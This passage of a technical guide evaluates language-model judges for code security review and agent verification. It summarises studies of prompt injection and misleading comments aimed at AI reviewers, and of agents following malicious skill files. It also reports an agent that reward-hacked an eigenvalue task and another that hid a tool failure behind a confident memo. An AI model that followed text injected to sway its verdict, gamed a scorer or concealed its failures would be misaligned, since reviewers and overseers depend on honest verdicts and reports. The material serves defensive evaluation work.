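| Failure | It passes the change, or flags it for an unrelated reason | It does what the text asks, changes its verdict or gives no usable verdict |
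| Clean control | The same change without the malicious part | The same change with neutral text of the same length |

Neither test requires a working attack. For the detection test, the judge can read samples from a public research collection without anyone running them. A tester can also add a harmless marker, such as code that writes a fixed word to a file unrelated to the task, and check whether the judge reports it. This tests whether the judge notices injected code, but not whether it recognises malicious code.

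For the task-keeping test, the marker can be a request to put an unusual word in a particular field of the answer. If the word appears there, the judge has followed the injected text. A judge that quotes the word while reporting the request has passed, so the scoring must distinguish reporting the request from following it. Some judges may follow a harmless request but refuse a harmful one, so testers should also compare verdicts on correct and wrong patches with and without the injected text.

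The clean controls for the task-keeping test should include legitimate text written for language models, such as the prompts in a chatbot's source code. A judge that rejects every patch that contains such text would be useless to a team that builds chatbots.

### Malicious packages

Most published detection rates come from tests on packages, the ready-made components that developers download from public registries. *How Effective Are NPM Malicious Package Detectors?* (Guo, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model tools and conventional scanners on 6,420 malicious and 7,288 harmless packages from npm, the main registry for JavaScript. The false alarm rates in this table are calculated from its results.

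| Tool | How it decides | Malicious packages caught | Harmless packages flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| IntelGuard | A language model compares the code with known malware | 93.8% | 1.5% |
| GuardDog | Fixed rules, including some that trace where data goes | 89.9% | 2.5% |
| SocketAI | A language model judges the code alone | 44.4% | 0.7% |
| Packj, without running the code | Flags any use of sensitive functions | 98.7% | 85.5% |

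IntelGuard and SocketAI used the same model, GPT-4.1 mini, but their recall (the share of malicious packages caught) differed by 49 points. Guo and colleagues attribute the gap to how each tool supplies and processes evidence. SocketAI prompts the model to challenge its earlier findings, which often led it to withdraw correct ones. SocketAI also reads at most 20 files per package, so some of the malicious code never reached the model.

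IntelGuard's lead over GuardDog is only about four points, and the test may favour both tools. Experts confirmed the malicious packages by looking at the places GuardDog and another scanner had marked, which probably helps GuardDog. IntelGuard's collection of threat reports may cover some of the test packages. GuardDog takes 2.6 seconds per package, compared with 146 for SocketAI.

Language models can also err in the opposite direction from SocketAI, by flagging too many harmless packages. *An Evaluation of Large Language Models for Detection of Malicious Python Packages* (Ryan, Khalil and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models with different prompts and settings. Only 1.6% of the configurations missed more than half of the malicious packages, but in 51% of the configurations, more than half of the flagged packages were harmless. The models also identified only 41% of the specific signs of malicious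 code that experts had labelled.

GPT-4.1 made no errors in most of its configurations, but the detection test had only 10 malicious and 93 harmless files. Even with no false alarms on 93 files, the actual rate could be as high as about 4%. The harmless packages were also unusually short, with at most 260 lines of code.

Earlier evidence also shows that language models have only a small advantage over conventional methods. *MalGuard* (2025) reports that GPT-3.5-turbo, now a very old model, had a recall 1.3 points higher than that of a random forest, an ordinary machine-learning classifier.

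### Backdoors in pull requests

A reviewer of pull requests sees changes to a working project instead of a complete package. In *PRWeaver*, Wang, Cheng and Xie (2026) built 208 malicious changes to ten real repositories. They ran an exploit to confirm each change created a security hole, and ran the relevant repository tests to confirm the software still worked. Every change passed those tests, so the tests would not have detected any of the attacks.

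Across six combinations of tool and model, three review tools detected 50% to 60% of the attacks when they reviewed pull requests one at a time, but only 16% to 22% when they reviewed a long series together. A team should therefore review each pull request separately, even if the model can read many at once.

For comparison, *Not In My Git Yard* (2026) describes Lily, a conventional tool that runs the software and looks for suspicious behaviour. Lily raised a false alarm in 17 of 8,640 runs on legitimate commits (0.2%) and in 43 of 1,000 runs on legitimate releases (4.3%). These results show how low a false alarm rate can be on ordinary commits, but not whether Lily is better than a language model, because the two studies used different code.

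### When almost every change is harmless

Suppose a team receives 1,000 changes, of which 2 are malicious. Its judge catches 90% of malicious changes and flags 5% of harmless ones. On average, it flags 1.8 malicious changes and 49.9 harmless ones.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious | 1.8 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Harmless | 49.9 | 948.1 | 998 |
| Total | 51.7 | 948.3 | 1,000 |

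The team has to investigate about 52 flags, of which about 2 are correct. If each takes 15 minutes, the team spends 13 hours on them, and reviewers who find nothing wrong 50 times may stop looking carefully.

Perfect recall would add only 0.2 correct flags. Lowering the false alarm rate to 0.2%, Lily's rate on commits, would cut the false flags from 50 to 2. A false alarm rate of 4%, which Ryan and colleagues' small sample can't rule out for GPT-4.1, would still produce 40 false flags.

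When malicious packages are rare, a larger share of a judge's flags will be wrong than in a balanced test set. About 98% of the packages that IntelGuard flagged were malicious, but so were almost half of all the packages in the test. If only 2 in 1,000 packages were malicious and the error rates stayed the same, only about 11% of its flags would be right.

Malicious packages may be even rarer in practice. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) reports on a detector that checked 91,949 packages from PyPI, the main Python registry, over 37 days. It found about 2.5 malicious packages a day, or one in every 1,000. Its developers had tuned it to a false alarm rate of 0.1%, so it raised only about 2 false alarms a day, and just over half of its flags were right.

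### Did the agent carry out a malicious instruction?

A judge may also have to decide from a trajectory whether an agent followed a malicious instruction. *Towards a Risk Assessment of Malicious Skill Files in Coding Agents* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) tested this with skill files, the instructions and scripts that an agent loads for particular kinds of work. Three small open models judged 5,629 runs by the coding agents Gemini CLI and Qwen Code. The judges flagged a run if the agent said it would execute the malicious command or confirmed that it had.

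| Judge | Gemini CLI runs flagged | Qwen Code runs flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 96.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 95.5% | 72.3% |
| Mistral 7B | 87.8% | 22.4% |
| Majority vote | 95.5% | 71.6% |
| Fleiss' kappa | 0.51 | −0.06 |

Fleiss' kappa extends Cohen's kappa to three or more judges by averaging agreement across pairs. As before, 0 means no more agreement than chance. For Gemini CLI, the judges together flagged 93.4% of runs, so two verdicts drawn at random would match 0.934² + 0.066² = 88% of the time. The published kappa implies that pairs of judges agreed about 94% of the time, only halfway from chance to perfect agreement. For Qwen Code, pairs agreed about 51% of the time, compared with about 53% expected by chance.

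Fleiss' kappa calculates chance agreement from the judges' combined flag rate, so it counts differences in strictness as disagreement. It can therefore be negative, as it was for Qwen Code, even when the judges' verdicts are related. If each judge had kept its own flag rate but flagged runs at random, pairs of judges would have agreed about 44% of the time, less than the actual 51%. Yang and colleagues explain that Qwen Code often mentioned the instruction and then moved on without clearly committing to it, which lenient and strict judges read differently.

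Although kappa was low, the majority vote was usually right when the judges disagreed. One of the researchers labelled 220 split runs without seeing the judges' votes, and the majority was right on 93.6% of them. But the majority may have depended heavily on Gemma. Llama flagged almost every Qwen Code run and Mistral flagged few, so Gemma probably cast the deciding vote in most cases.

Yang and colleagues also required the judges to quote their evidence, because in early tests one judge had invented the quotes for most of the runs it flagged. A program discarded a flag if the quoted text wasn't in the log, or if every quoted line was a refusal. These checks take little compute and would suit other judges that read trajectories.

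The labels record what the agent said, not what happened on the computer. A separate check confirmed that the command ran in only one of the 5,629 runs, mainly because the experiment stopped each agent after two minutes and restricted its access. A newer model, GPT-5.4 mini, agreed less well with the human labels when it decided the split cases, because it tended to judge the outcome instead of the stated intention. A team needs to decide whether to measure stated intentions or outcomes before comparing judges.

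### Text addressed to the judge

Text embedded in student code has altered the grades that language models give, as Sahoo, Prasad and colleagues report in *The Compliance Paradox* (2026).

The effect of injected payloads on security reviews varies. In Cloudflare's *Adversarial deception* (2026), seven unnamed models judged 100 scripts known to be malicious or abusive, with and without notices telling AI reviewers that the code was safe. In one condition, a cheaper model's detection rate fell from 90% to 67%. In another, a flagship model's rate rose from 67% to 76%, apparently because it treated the notices as a sign of malicious code.

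All of the scripts in Cloudflare's test were harmful, so the test can't show whether the suspicious model would also reject harmless code with similar text. Some models refused or gave garbled answers in certain conditions, and Cloudflare left malformed answers out of its detection rates. In a real pipeline, a missing verdict should block the change until someone reviews it.

### Do misleading comments work?

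Ordinary comments can make judges more lenient, as the "correct code" experiment showed, but the evidence on comments meant to hide a security flaw is mixed. Thornton (2026), in *LLM Code Reviewers Are Harder to Fool Than You Think*, found no significant effect. He wrote 100 short programs, each with one vulnerability, and tested eight models with and without comments that falsely described the code as safe.

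When the code had no comments, the five commercial models, including Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2, found 89% to 96% of the vulnerabilities. With the misleading comments, they missed 14 they had previously found and found 13 they had previously missed. The three open models also gained and lost detections in about equal numbers.

Liu and Gao (2026), in *Trusting the Tool*, summarise studies that found the opposite. In one, misleading text around pull requests hid 32 of 33 real vulnerabilities from production review systems. In another, called ALIBI, comments with false safety claims helped vulnerable code evade language-model detectors.

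Liu and Gao's own experiment used notes from a program-analysis tool instead of comments. They gave models real C and C++ functions with either true notes or a false assurance that a missing safety check was present. The false assurance lowered detection by 11 points for one model and by 13 to 19 points for four of seven others. Notes that falsely reported a missing check never significantly lowered accuracy, and the models disputed them far more often than the false assurances.

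Thornton's result is good evidence that a fixed set of comments doesn't reliably mislead these models about short, self-contained programs. It is weaker evidence about real repositories or about an attacker who adapts to a particular judge. His programs were mostly easy for the commercial models, which may have made false claims easier to reject. The programs were harder for the open models, but those models showed no clear effect either. He also counted an answer as correct if it contained a relevant keyword, so a judge could sometimes get credit for repeating a term from the comment. The studies that found an effect are enough reason for a team to assume that an untested judge can be misled.

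### Removing comments or distrusting them

A team can remove comments before the judge sees the code, or leave them in and tell the judge not to trust them. Removal doesn't depend on the judge following an instruction. According to Liu and Gao's summary, ALIBI found that separating the code from claims the judge couldn't verify worked better than telling the judge to distrust them. Cloudflare also recommends removing comments, but doesn't report testing this defence separately.

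Thornton's results are weak evidence that removing comments harms detection. He advises against removing them because DeepSeek Chat's detection rate fell from 93% with misleading comments to 89% with none. But he found this same four-point difference statistically insignificant in his main experiment, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.2 did slightly better after comments were removed.

Telling the commercial models to treat all comments as untrusted reduced the number of vulnerabilities they newly missed from 14 to 4. Some of that drop may be ordinary inconsistency, since almost as many verdicts had changed in the other direction under the standard prompt. In Liu and Gao's experiment, the best instruction raised accuracy by 18 points on the first set of functions but did not help on new ones. Checking each claim against the code in a separate request, then showing the judge which claims were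 false, worked better. It raised accuracy by 12 points for one model on 300 new pairs of functions, but the gain for a second model was smaller and could have been chance.

Removing comments is the better default for a security verdict, as long as the team keeps the original. The original matters because comments may explain why unusual code is safe, and text addressed to an AI reviewer may be a sign of an attack. A separate program can search the original for such text and send it to a person. Removing comments leaves the other text in a change untouched, so the team still needs to run the task-keeping test afterwards.

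Thornton also ran the judge both with and without comments and counted a vulnerability as found if either run reported it. This detected 96.1% of the vulnerabilities, compared with 93.2% from the run without comments alone, but he didn't measure false alarms. If each run flags 5% of harmless changes, the two together flag between 5% and 10%. Among the 1,000 changes in the earlier example, that means up to 50 more false flags.

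## Combining the judge with compilers, tests and state checks

Running the same judge again gives a second opinion on the code but no new evidence about what the code does. Deterministic checks, which are programs that apply fixed rules, can provide that evidence by compiling the code, running it or reading the final state of the database. These checks are sometimes wrong too, so a team that uses both needs a rule for cases where the check and the judge disagree.

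### Who has the last word

- **Checks first:** the checks run on every output, and the judge sees only what passes. A failed check is final, even if the judge would have accepted the work. The judge can still reject work that passed.
- **Results as evidence:** the judge reads the check results together with the work and gives the verdict. It can overrule a failed test, rightly or wrongly.
- **Judge-run checks:** the judge chooses what to check and runs the commands itself. It usually also interprets the results and so has the last word, but a program can instead calculate the verdict from them.

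Running checks before the judge works well when a failure is conclusive, as when code doesn't parse. This order would have stopped the files with missing brackets that DeepSeek-Coder passed in the experiment by Sollenberger and colleagues. When a check often fails correct work, a person or a model has to interpret its results.

### Running the checks before the judge

In the batch of 60 correct and 40 wrong patches, the judge alone passed 54 correct patches and 20 wrong ones. Suppose a compiler and a test suite run first and remove 24 wrong patches but no correct ones. If the judge's error rates stay the same, it still passes 54 correct patches but only 8 of the 16 remaining wrong ones.

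The remaining faults are probably harder to find, because the checks have already removed the patches that crash or visibly break something. The last row of the table shows the result if the judge passes 12 of the 16.

| Arrangement | Correct patches passed | Wrong patches passed | Share of passed patches that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge alone | 54 | 20 | 73% |
| Checks alone | 60 | 16 | 79% |
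| Checks, then judge, same error rates | 54 | 8 | 87% |
| Checks, then judge, harder faults | 54 | 12 | 82% |

With the harder faults, adding the judge to the checks removes four wrong patches and six correct ones. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how harmful it is to accept a wrong patch compared with rejecting a correct one. The judge accepts 75% of the wrong patches that pass the checks, compared with 50% of those in the full batch, so a team that runs checks first should measure its judge on work that has passed them.

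False rejections also add up. If flawed tests remove 6 of the 60 correct patches, only 54 reach the judge, which passes about 49 of them at its usual rate. The combined false rejection rate is then about 19%, compared with 10% for the judge alone.

### What screenshots don't show

Checks can beat a judge by a wide margin when they read information that the judge doesn't have. In *OpenComputer*, Wei, Ma and colleagues (2026) built tasks for agents in 33 desktop programs, including browsers, spreadsheets and the 3D editor Blender. For each program, an AI agent wrote checks that read the program's state from saved files, databases or programming interfaces.

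The researchers then compared two automated evaluators with human verdicts on completed runs from 120 tasks. The LLM judge read the agent's reasoning and actions to find the relevant steps, then scored a checklist from the screenshots of those steps. It could request more screenshots. The state checks used the same checklist.

| Evaluator | Runs where the verdict matched the humans' | Checklist items that matched |
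|---|---|---|
| State checks | 113 of 120 | 97.3% |
| LLM judge | 95 of 120 | 92.2% |

The gap is unlikely to be due to chance. Even if the judge and the checks never erred on the same run, the judge alone would have been wrong on 25 runs and the checks alone on 7, and a split that uneven would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The judge missed errors that were tiny or invisible on the screen. In one example, the agent typed "alpha beta" into a single spreadsheet cell when the task required two adjacent cells. The sheet looked almost right, but the saved workbook showed which cell held which text. In another, an error line in the terminal and a missing output file revealed the failure, but a screenshot captured only part of the terminal. A judge can also miss a change to a field inside a collapsed panel.

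The comparison therefore tests the judge's access to information as much as its judgment. A judge that could open the workbook might have done much better. The choice of tasks also favours the checks, because Wei and colleagues excluded 17 tasks with criteria that code couldn't fully check. For instance, code can check that a diagram contains an arrow but may not be able to check whether the arrow visibly connects the right two boxes. A judge that can see the diagram is useful for criteria like that.

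The checks also needed a lot of repair before they did this well. Earlier versions had passed their own tests but agreed with the humans on only 85.2% of the same 120 tasks, or about 102, seven more than the judge. To find the errors, the researchers ran an agent on 450 simple tasks and compared the checks' results with a language model's verdicts. The two disagreed on 159 tasks, and the researchers attributed 76 of these to faulty checks. An automated procedure fixed the checks in 68 of those 76 cases.

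One faulty check looked for tags in a database file where the current version of darktable, a photo program, no longer stores them. The query failed with a missing-table error, and the check treated the error as proof that the tags didn't exist. The agent had completed all ten parts of the task but got credit for only six.

Always accepting the check's result would have given the wrong verdict in almost half of those 159 disagreements. A team with new checks should therefore have someone review a sample of disagreements before treating a failed check as final. A check that crashes should report an error instead of a failure.

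### Sorting test failures at Meta

Sometimes a check works correctly but its result is ambiguous. *Just-in-Time Catching Test Generation at Meta* (Becker, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that writes new tests for risky code changes and looks for those that pass on the old version of the code but fail on the new one. Such a failure shows that the code's behaviour changed, but the change may be a bug or what the engineer wanted.

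Three language models judge each failure. They see the test, the error message and execution trace, the code change, and a language model's inference about what the engineer intended. A separate program applies fixed rules. For example, it marks a failure as a likely false alarm if the test runner crashed, and as a likely bug if behaviour changed when the engineer only meant to reorganise the code. A person then reviews the highest-ranked failures and decides whether to contact the engineer.

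The judges reduced human review of 600 failures by about 70%. Their precision in identifying false alarms was over 98%, but Becker and colleagues point out that this is weak evidence of the judges' accuracy, because almost all the failures were false alarms. They believe the judges discarded no real bugs, but don't give a measured rate.

The team contacted 41 engineers, and 8 confirmed a bug. Four of those bugs would have caused serious failures in production. Overall, 19.5% of the reports were right, with a 95% confidence interval of about 10% to 34%.

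That is a low share, but engineers dismissed the false alarms, which were intended changes, within a few minutes. The message described the changed behaviour, so engineers could say whether they expected it without reading the test. Leaving the final decision to the engineer also makes sense because the engineer knows what the change was for, while the judges have to infer it.

### A judge that can overrule the tests

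*SWE-Cycle* (Guan, Fu and colleagues, 2026) gives the judge more authority. Its SWE-Judge, based on Claude Opus 4.5, works in the same environment as the coding agent it evaluates. It reads the agent's changes, compares them with the official fix, runs tests and interprets the raw logs. It gives two scores from 0 to 2, one for the code as written and one for how it behaves when run.

The benchmark has 489 issues. For each issue, agents either do one of three tasks (setting up the environment, fixing the issue or writing tests) or do all three in a single session. Human reviewers examined 371 single-task cases in which SWE-Judge disagreed with the benchmark's scoring scripts.

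| Task | Cases | Humans agreed with SWE-Judge | Humans agreed with the script | Neither was right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixing the issue | 93 | 88 | 2 | 3 |
| Writing tests | 173 | 173 | 0 | 0 |
| Setting up the environment | 105 | 105 | 0 | 0 |

The reviewers behind these results weren't independent of the judge. Before deciding, they read SWE-Judge's scores and reasoning, along with an analysis written by a language model, whereas the script gave them only a pass-or-fail verdict and logs. Reviewers who saw neither verdict would provide a fairer test. They might still side with the judge in most cases, since flawed tests are common, but the 98.6% overall agreement is probably too high.

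Some of the scripts' errors also had little to do with judgment. In a wider set of 3,267 disagreements, Guan and colleagues attributed 36.0% to scripts that were too strict, 27.0% to scripts that were too lenient and 32.8% to scripts that broke down. A team can fix a broken script without letting a language model overrule the tests.

SWE-Judge would probably do worse on new work, which has no official fix to compare it with. When the researchers withheld the official fix, the scores for the code as written rose by 18.4 percentage points, apparently because the judge missed faults that the comparison had helped it find.

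A judge that can run tests doesn't always run them. When agents did all three parts of the work, SWE-Judge ran tests in only 45.7% of its evaluations and wrote its own evaluation scripts in 34.6%, so it did neither in at least about a fifth of them. A team can prevent this by requiring certain checks and having a program confirm from the log that they ran.

### Taking the final verdict away from the model

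*Agent-as-a-Verifier* (Sun, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system in which language models choose and run the checks, but a program with fixed rules calculates the verdict. The system follows these steps.

1. A model lists the claims in the agent's run and notes which ones depend on others. A program links the recorded tool calls and their results to these claims, so that a claim about an action doesn't rest on the agent's summary.
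2. Another model writes the conditions that the finished work must meet. It sees the task and basic information about the starting state, but not the agent's run. This keeps the agent from redefining success as, say, passing the tests it was given.
3. A critic looks for gaps in the conditions. It tries to describe a result that meets all of them but fails the task, or one that solves the task but breaks a condition. If it succeeds, the system revises the conditions.
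4. For each condition, one model proposes a check, another runs it and a third reviews whether the check ran properly and settles the question.
5. The program combines the results. One conclusive failure of a required condition refutes the work. If every condition holds, the program reports the work as verified, or as supported if some evidence is weaker. If some conditions are impossible to check and the rest hold, the result is partial. A crashed check leaves the work unverified.

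The agent's log alone can't establish that the final result is correct, so at least one check has to examine the files or program the agent left behind. The models can still choose a bad condition or an unsuitable check, so passing these checks doesn't prove the result is correct.

Sun and colleagues tested the system on 445 recorded runs from Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of tasks that agents carry out through typed commands. Each of 89 tasks had five runs, and the system had to pick one that had passed the benchmark's tests. The choice mattered for only 36 tasks, because either all five runs or none had passed on the others.

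| Method | Success on all 89 tasks | Success on the 36 mixed tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Executed checks, GPT-5.6 Luna | 80 | 30 |
| Scores from the recorded run, GPT-5.6 Luna | 74 | 24 |
| Scores from the recorded run, DeepSeek V4 Flash | about 78 | about 28 |

The second and third rows use the method from *LLM-as-a-Verifier*, which scores the record without running anything. With GPT-5.6 Luna, 77% of the method's scores on the mixed tasks fell between 0.45 and 0.55, so its choices often depended on tiny differences between scores.

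The evidence that executed checks do better is fairly weak. Their six-task lead is statistically significant only if the scoring method never succeeded where the checks failed. If the split was seven tasks to one, a gap that size would occur by chance about 7% of the time. The counting also favours the executed checks. A task counted as a success if a passing run was among those tied for first place, and a system with five possible verdicts produces more ties than one with fine-grained scores. Someone who had to submit a single run would sometimes have to guess among the tied runs.

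Each of the six misses has a known cause. In two tasks, the system verified a failed run because its checks relied on data the agent had produced. In two others, it read a requirement too literally and refuted the task's only passing run. One of those runs had imported Python's standard `sys` module, although the task named only three other modules. In the last two tasks, the system couldn't run the decisive checks. A stronger model fixed some of the errors the researchers had found, but it still relied on a database the agent itself had repaired and still treated the `sys` import as a violation.

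The researchers also let an agent use the system while it worked. With it, the agent solved 73 of 87 Terminal-Bench tasks, up from 63, and did better on mathematics and security tasks. But these runs took about ten times as long, and the agent received feedback and further chances to correct its work. Some of the improvement might come from the extra computation, so a fair comparison would give the agent the same amount without the system.

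### A refutation that contradicted the reward

In one run, the system found an error that the benchmark had missed. The task was to write a fast program that finds the largest eigenvalue by absolute value, λ, of a matrix *A*, and a matching eigenvector *v*. These must satisfy *Av* = λ*v* within a small tolerance.

The agent's program used a shortcut for two-by-two matrices. If the top row was (*a*, *b*) and *b* wasn't zero, it calculated the eigenvector for eigenvalue λ as (*b*, λ − *a*). This formula is mathematically correct, but a computer stores numbers with limited precision, so when λ and *a* are huge and almost equal, their difference can be rounded to zero.

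The system tried 4,083 matrices and found one where this happens, with approximately these entries:

*A* = [[−5.4 × 10²³, −5.4 × 10²³], [−0.53, 0.93]]

The true difference between λ and *a* is less than 1, but the numbers that the computer can store at that size are about 67 million apart. It therefore calculates λ − *a* as zero, and after scaling, the eigenvector becomes (−1, 0). The two sides of the equation are then:

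*Av* = (5.44 × 10²³, 0.53)

λ*v* = (5.44 × 10²³, 0)

The second entries don't match, so the program fails the task's condition. The standard NumPy routine succeeds on the same matrix, so an acceptable answer exists.

The benchmark gave this run full reward. Its correctness tests tried only one matrix of each size from two-by-two to ten-by-ten. Its speed test used 100 more matrices of each size but never checked the answers.

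Sun and colleagues call the agent's solution reward hacking, meaning that it exploited a weakness in the scoring. The agent kept the shortcut even after one of its own stress tests reported a failure on a two-by-two matrix. But the counterexample is extreme, so the flaw could equally well be called a bug on unusual inputs. The refutation is correct under either description, and anyone can confirm it by running the program on the counterexample matrix. If the benchmark's reward were the reference label, this correct refutation would count as a false rejection.

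Executed checks are slow. Each run took about 3 minutes to produce and tens of minutes to verify. A team could save time by using the full procedure only for disputed or high-risk work.

### When the tool is wrong

A judge that reads tool output can also accept a false result, as Liu and Gao found with false assurances. Their tool uses static analysis, which examines code without running it, to list the risky operations in a function, such as reading an array at a given position. For each operation, it lists which safety conditions hold and which the function doesn't guarantee.

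The study used 916 pairs of functions, each consisting of a vulnerable version and its repaired version. Eleven model configurations gave verdicts under some or all of six conditions:

- no notes,
- all the true notes,
- only true notes about the operations affected by the repair,
- only true notes about other operations,
- a false assurance that a missing safety check was present in the vulnerable version,
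- a false alarm that a safety check was missing from the repaired version.

For example, one vulnerable function never checks whether an array position is negative. The model is given a false assurance that line 12 does this check, but line 12 contains only `return -1;`. The model also has the code, so it could detect the contradiction.

The researchers measured the effect of false notes by comparing them with true notes about the same operations, placed in the same positions, so that only the truth of the notes differed. The table shows the share of correct verdicts for the first four configurations.

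| Model | Vulnerable code, true notes | Vulnerable code, false assurance | Repaired code, true notes | Repaired code, false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek Chat | 75% | 64% | 67% | 79% |
| DeepSeek Flash, with reasoning | 87% | 90% | 37% | 55% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, with reasoning | 97% | 83% | 29% | 32% |
| Qwen Plus | 88% | 87% | 31% | 39% |

False assurances made DeepSeek Chat miss more vulnerabilities, and false alarms made it more accurate on repaired code. V4 Pro had a similar drop on vulnerable code, but that comparison covers only 29 functions. Qwen Plus seemed unaffected at first, but its detection rate fell from 89% to 78% on a new set of functions.

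Accuracy can hide the effect because some models call almost everything vulnerable, whatever the notes say. Liu and Gao therefore measured how far each kind of false note moved verdicts towards its own claim:

asymmetry = rise in "safe" verdicts after false assurances − rise in "vulnerable" verdicts after false alarms

In seven further models, notes containing false assurances raised the share of "safe" verdicts by 11 points on average, while notes containing false alarms lowered the share of "vulnerable" verdicts by 6. The average asymmetry was 16 points after rounding (95% confidence interval 10 to 24), where zero would mean that a judge followed both kinds of note equally. The researchers had fixed this hypothesis and its analysis before running the seven models.

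This is probably because an alarm leads the model to inspect the operation, find the safety check and reject the alarm, while an assurance makes it less likely to look. DeepSeek Chat explicitly disputed the notes in 80% of its answers to false alarms but only 28% of its answers to false assurances.

When asked separately to check each claim against the code, DeepSeek Chat refuted 76% of the false assurances and 79% of the false alarms. So the difference comes mainly from whether the model checks a claim, though this follow-up used only one model.

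In Shahriar and colleagues' study, by contrast, an earlier verdict of SAFE or VULNERABLE mostly changed how much code the judges flagged overall. Unlike a specific alarm, a bare label gives the judge no indication of where to look.

### What to show the judge

Showing the judges all the true notes raised accuracy by only 2 points for the two models tested, and the increase could have been chance. Adding a tool's full report to the prompt may therefore not improve the verdicts. Showing the report makes more sense when it contains information the judge can't get from reading the code, such as the result of running it.

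Alarms are relatively safe to show the judge, especially with a file name and line number so that it can check them. Assurances, such as a note that "this value is always within bounds", need more care. When these notes were true, removing them from the prompt lowered DeepSeek Chat's vulnerability detection rate by 10 points. Printing the relevant line of code beside each note didn't help, even when that line contradicted the note.

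Checking the claims in a separate request is still the best-supported remedy, despite its mixed results. In development, showing the judge which claims the code contradicted worked better than silently removing them. But in the follow-up with DeepSeek Chat, the check rejected 45% of the true concerns and only 2% of the true assurances. A team could check only the assurances and leave the concerns as they are, though Liu and Gao didn't test that combination.

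The judge can also review the code first, then read the notes and reconsider. In development, this was the only method that made true notes measurably useful, raising accuracy by 5 points, but it gave little protection against false assurances.

The study didn't cover test results, but "all tests passed" is also an assurance, and it can mislead the judge even when it is true. In the example with 100 patches, it would be true of all 16 wrong patches that reach the judge. If the message makes the judge less careful, the judge will miss more faults in those patches. A team can test this by judging the same passing patches with and without the message. Until then, it is safer to leave the message out, because every patch at that stage has passed and the message can't help the judge tell correct patches from wrong ones.

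## Turning requirements into specifications that a solver can check

A team can write a requirement as a specification, a precise statement in a formal language that a machine can process. A program can then work out by logic whether the code or the agent's run meets it, without anyone having to run commands and compare the results. A solver is a program that determines whether any combination of values meets a set of logical conditions. Dafny, a programming language with built-in specifications, uses a solver called Z3 for its proofs. A proof assistant, such as Lean, accepts a proof only if every step follows from the rules of logic.

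A proof about a program covers every possible input, not just the ones someone chose to test. But solvers and proof assistants need formal input, while people write requirements in ordinary language and agents leave long logs. A language model therefore translates the requirement into a specification and extracts the relevant facts from the code or log. The solver or proof assistant then checks whether those facts meet the specification.

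### A refund rule, from sentence to verdict

Suppose a shop's policy is to "refund only orders cancelled within 24 hours". The language model turns this into a condition on two timestamps and an action, where the arrow means "if the left side is true, the right side must be true":

refund issued → cancellation time − order time ≤ 24 hours

It then extracts the facts from three runs.

| Run | Order placed | Order cancelled | Refund issued | Verdict |
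|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Monday 10:00 | Tuesday 09:00 | Yes | Satisfies the rule (23 hours) |
| B | Monday 10:00 | Tuesday 15:00 | Yes | Violates the rule (29 hours) |
| C | Monday 10:00 | Tuesday 15:00 | No | Satisfies the rule (no refund) |

An agent that never refunds anything would also satisfy this rule in every run, so a duty to refund needs a separate condition.

An ordinary program could check these runs just as well, because all the values are known. A solver is more useful when some values are not fixed, for example when checking whether the shop's refund code obeys the rule for every possible pair of timestamps.

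*interwhen* (2026) describes a similar check for the retail tasks in tau2-bench, where refunds for cancelled orders may go only to the original payment source. A language model writes a function that checks this rule before the agent cancels an order. The model also writes a specification and a Lean proof that the function matches the specification, but the proof doesn't show that the specification matches the shop's policy.

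### Correct proofs of wrong verdicts

The refund check can go wrong in translation. If the model confuses "refund only" with "refund all", it reverses the condition:

cancellation time − order time ≤ 24 hours → refund issued

Run B now passes, because the reversed condition requires nothing when a cancellation is late. *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026) calls a translation sound if everything it allows is intended, and complete if it allows everything intended. The reversed rule is unsound because it allows late refunds, and incomplete because it forbids withholding a refund after a timely cancellation, which the original sentence permits.

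The model can also extract a wrong fact. Suppose it translates the rule correctly, but the log of run B includes another order, cancelled on Tuesday at 09:00, and the model copies that time. The solver receives a difference of 23 hours and passes the run.

In both cases the result is a false acceptance even though the solver works correctly, because its proof shows only that the verdict follows from the translated condition and the extracted facts.

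### FormalJudge

*FORMALJUDGE* (Zhou, Sheng and colleagues, 2026) uses this approach to judge agents' trajectories. A language model breaks the requirements into small factual questions, most of them yes-or-no. A program answers some of these directly from structured data, such as prices, and the model answers the rest from the relevant parts of the run. The system then writes Dafny code that combines the answers, and Z3 computes the verdict.

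In one case, an agent had to summarise a PDF, but its reading tool failed. The agent wrote a detailed memo anyway and didn't mention the problem. FormalJudge extracted these three facts and applied a fixed rule:

deceptive = tool error AND substantive answer AND no disclosure

A judge that gave a direct verdict called the run honest, and so did one that reasoned step by step.

The researchers tested runs by seven agent models on three benchmarks, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the judge. They describe six ways of using a language model for comparison:

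- asking for a direct verdict,
- asking for step-by-step reasoning,
- supplying labelled examples,
- supplying the run in a structured format,
- having the judge write Python checks,
- having it extract facts and then reason about them without a solver.

The table gives average accuracy over the seven agents, calculated from the published results. The structured format had higher average accuracy than step-by-step reasoning and labelled examples on all three benchmarks.

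| Benchmark | Direct verdict | Structured run | Python checks | FormalJudge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-SafetyBench (risky requests) | 59.9% | 65.3% | 66.4% | 76.2% |
| VitaBench (deliveries, shops and travel) | 66.2% | 67.3% | 69.8% | 74.8% |
| Deceivers (tools broken on purpose) | 65.4% | 73.9% | 74.7% | 93.7% |

It's unclear how much of the improvement comes from the solver, because the main results omit the most informative comparison, which would be extracting facts without a solver. A verdict on a recorded run concerns only one execution, so a correct Python script would reach the same verdict as the solver from the same facts and conditions. Zhou and colleagues argue that Python checks are weaker because they test particular executions instead of proving a property for all inputs, but that difference doesn't matter when judging a single run. FormalJudge's lead over Python therefore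 probably comes from better questions and facts. On VitaBench, FormalJudge also used a language model to aggregate the results, so the solver may not have determined the final verdict.

The reference labels weren't independent of the method either. According to the main text, they came from a majority vote of GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5, which also served as the judge. The appendix instead describes Claude as the only labeller for VitaBench. The baselines used Claude too, so this overlap doesn't by itself explain FormalJudge's lead, but the accuracies mostly measure agreement with language models' verdicts.

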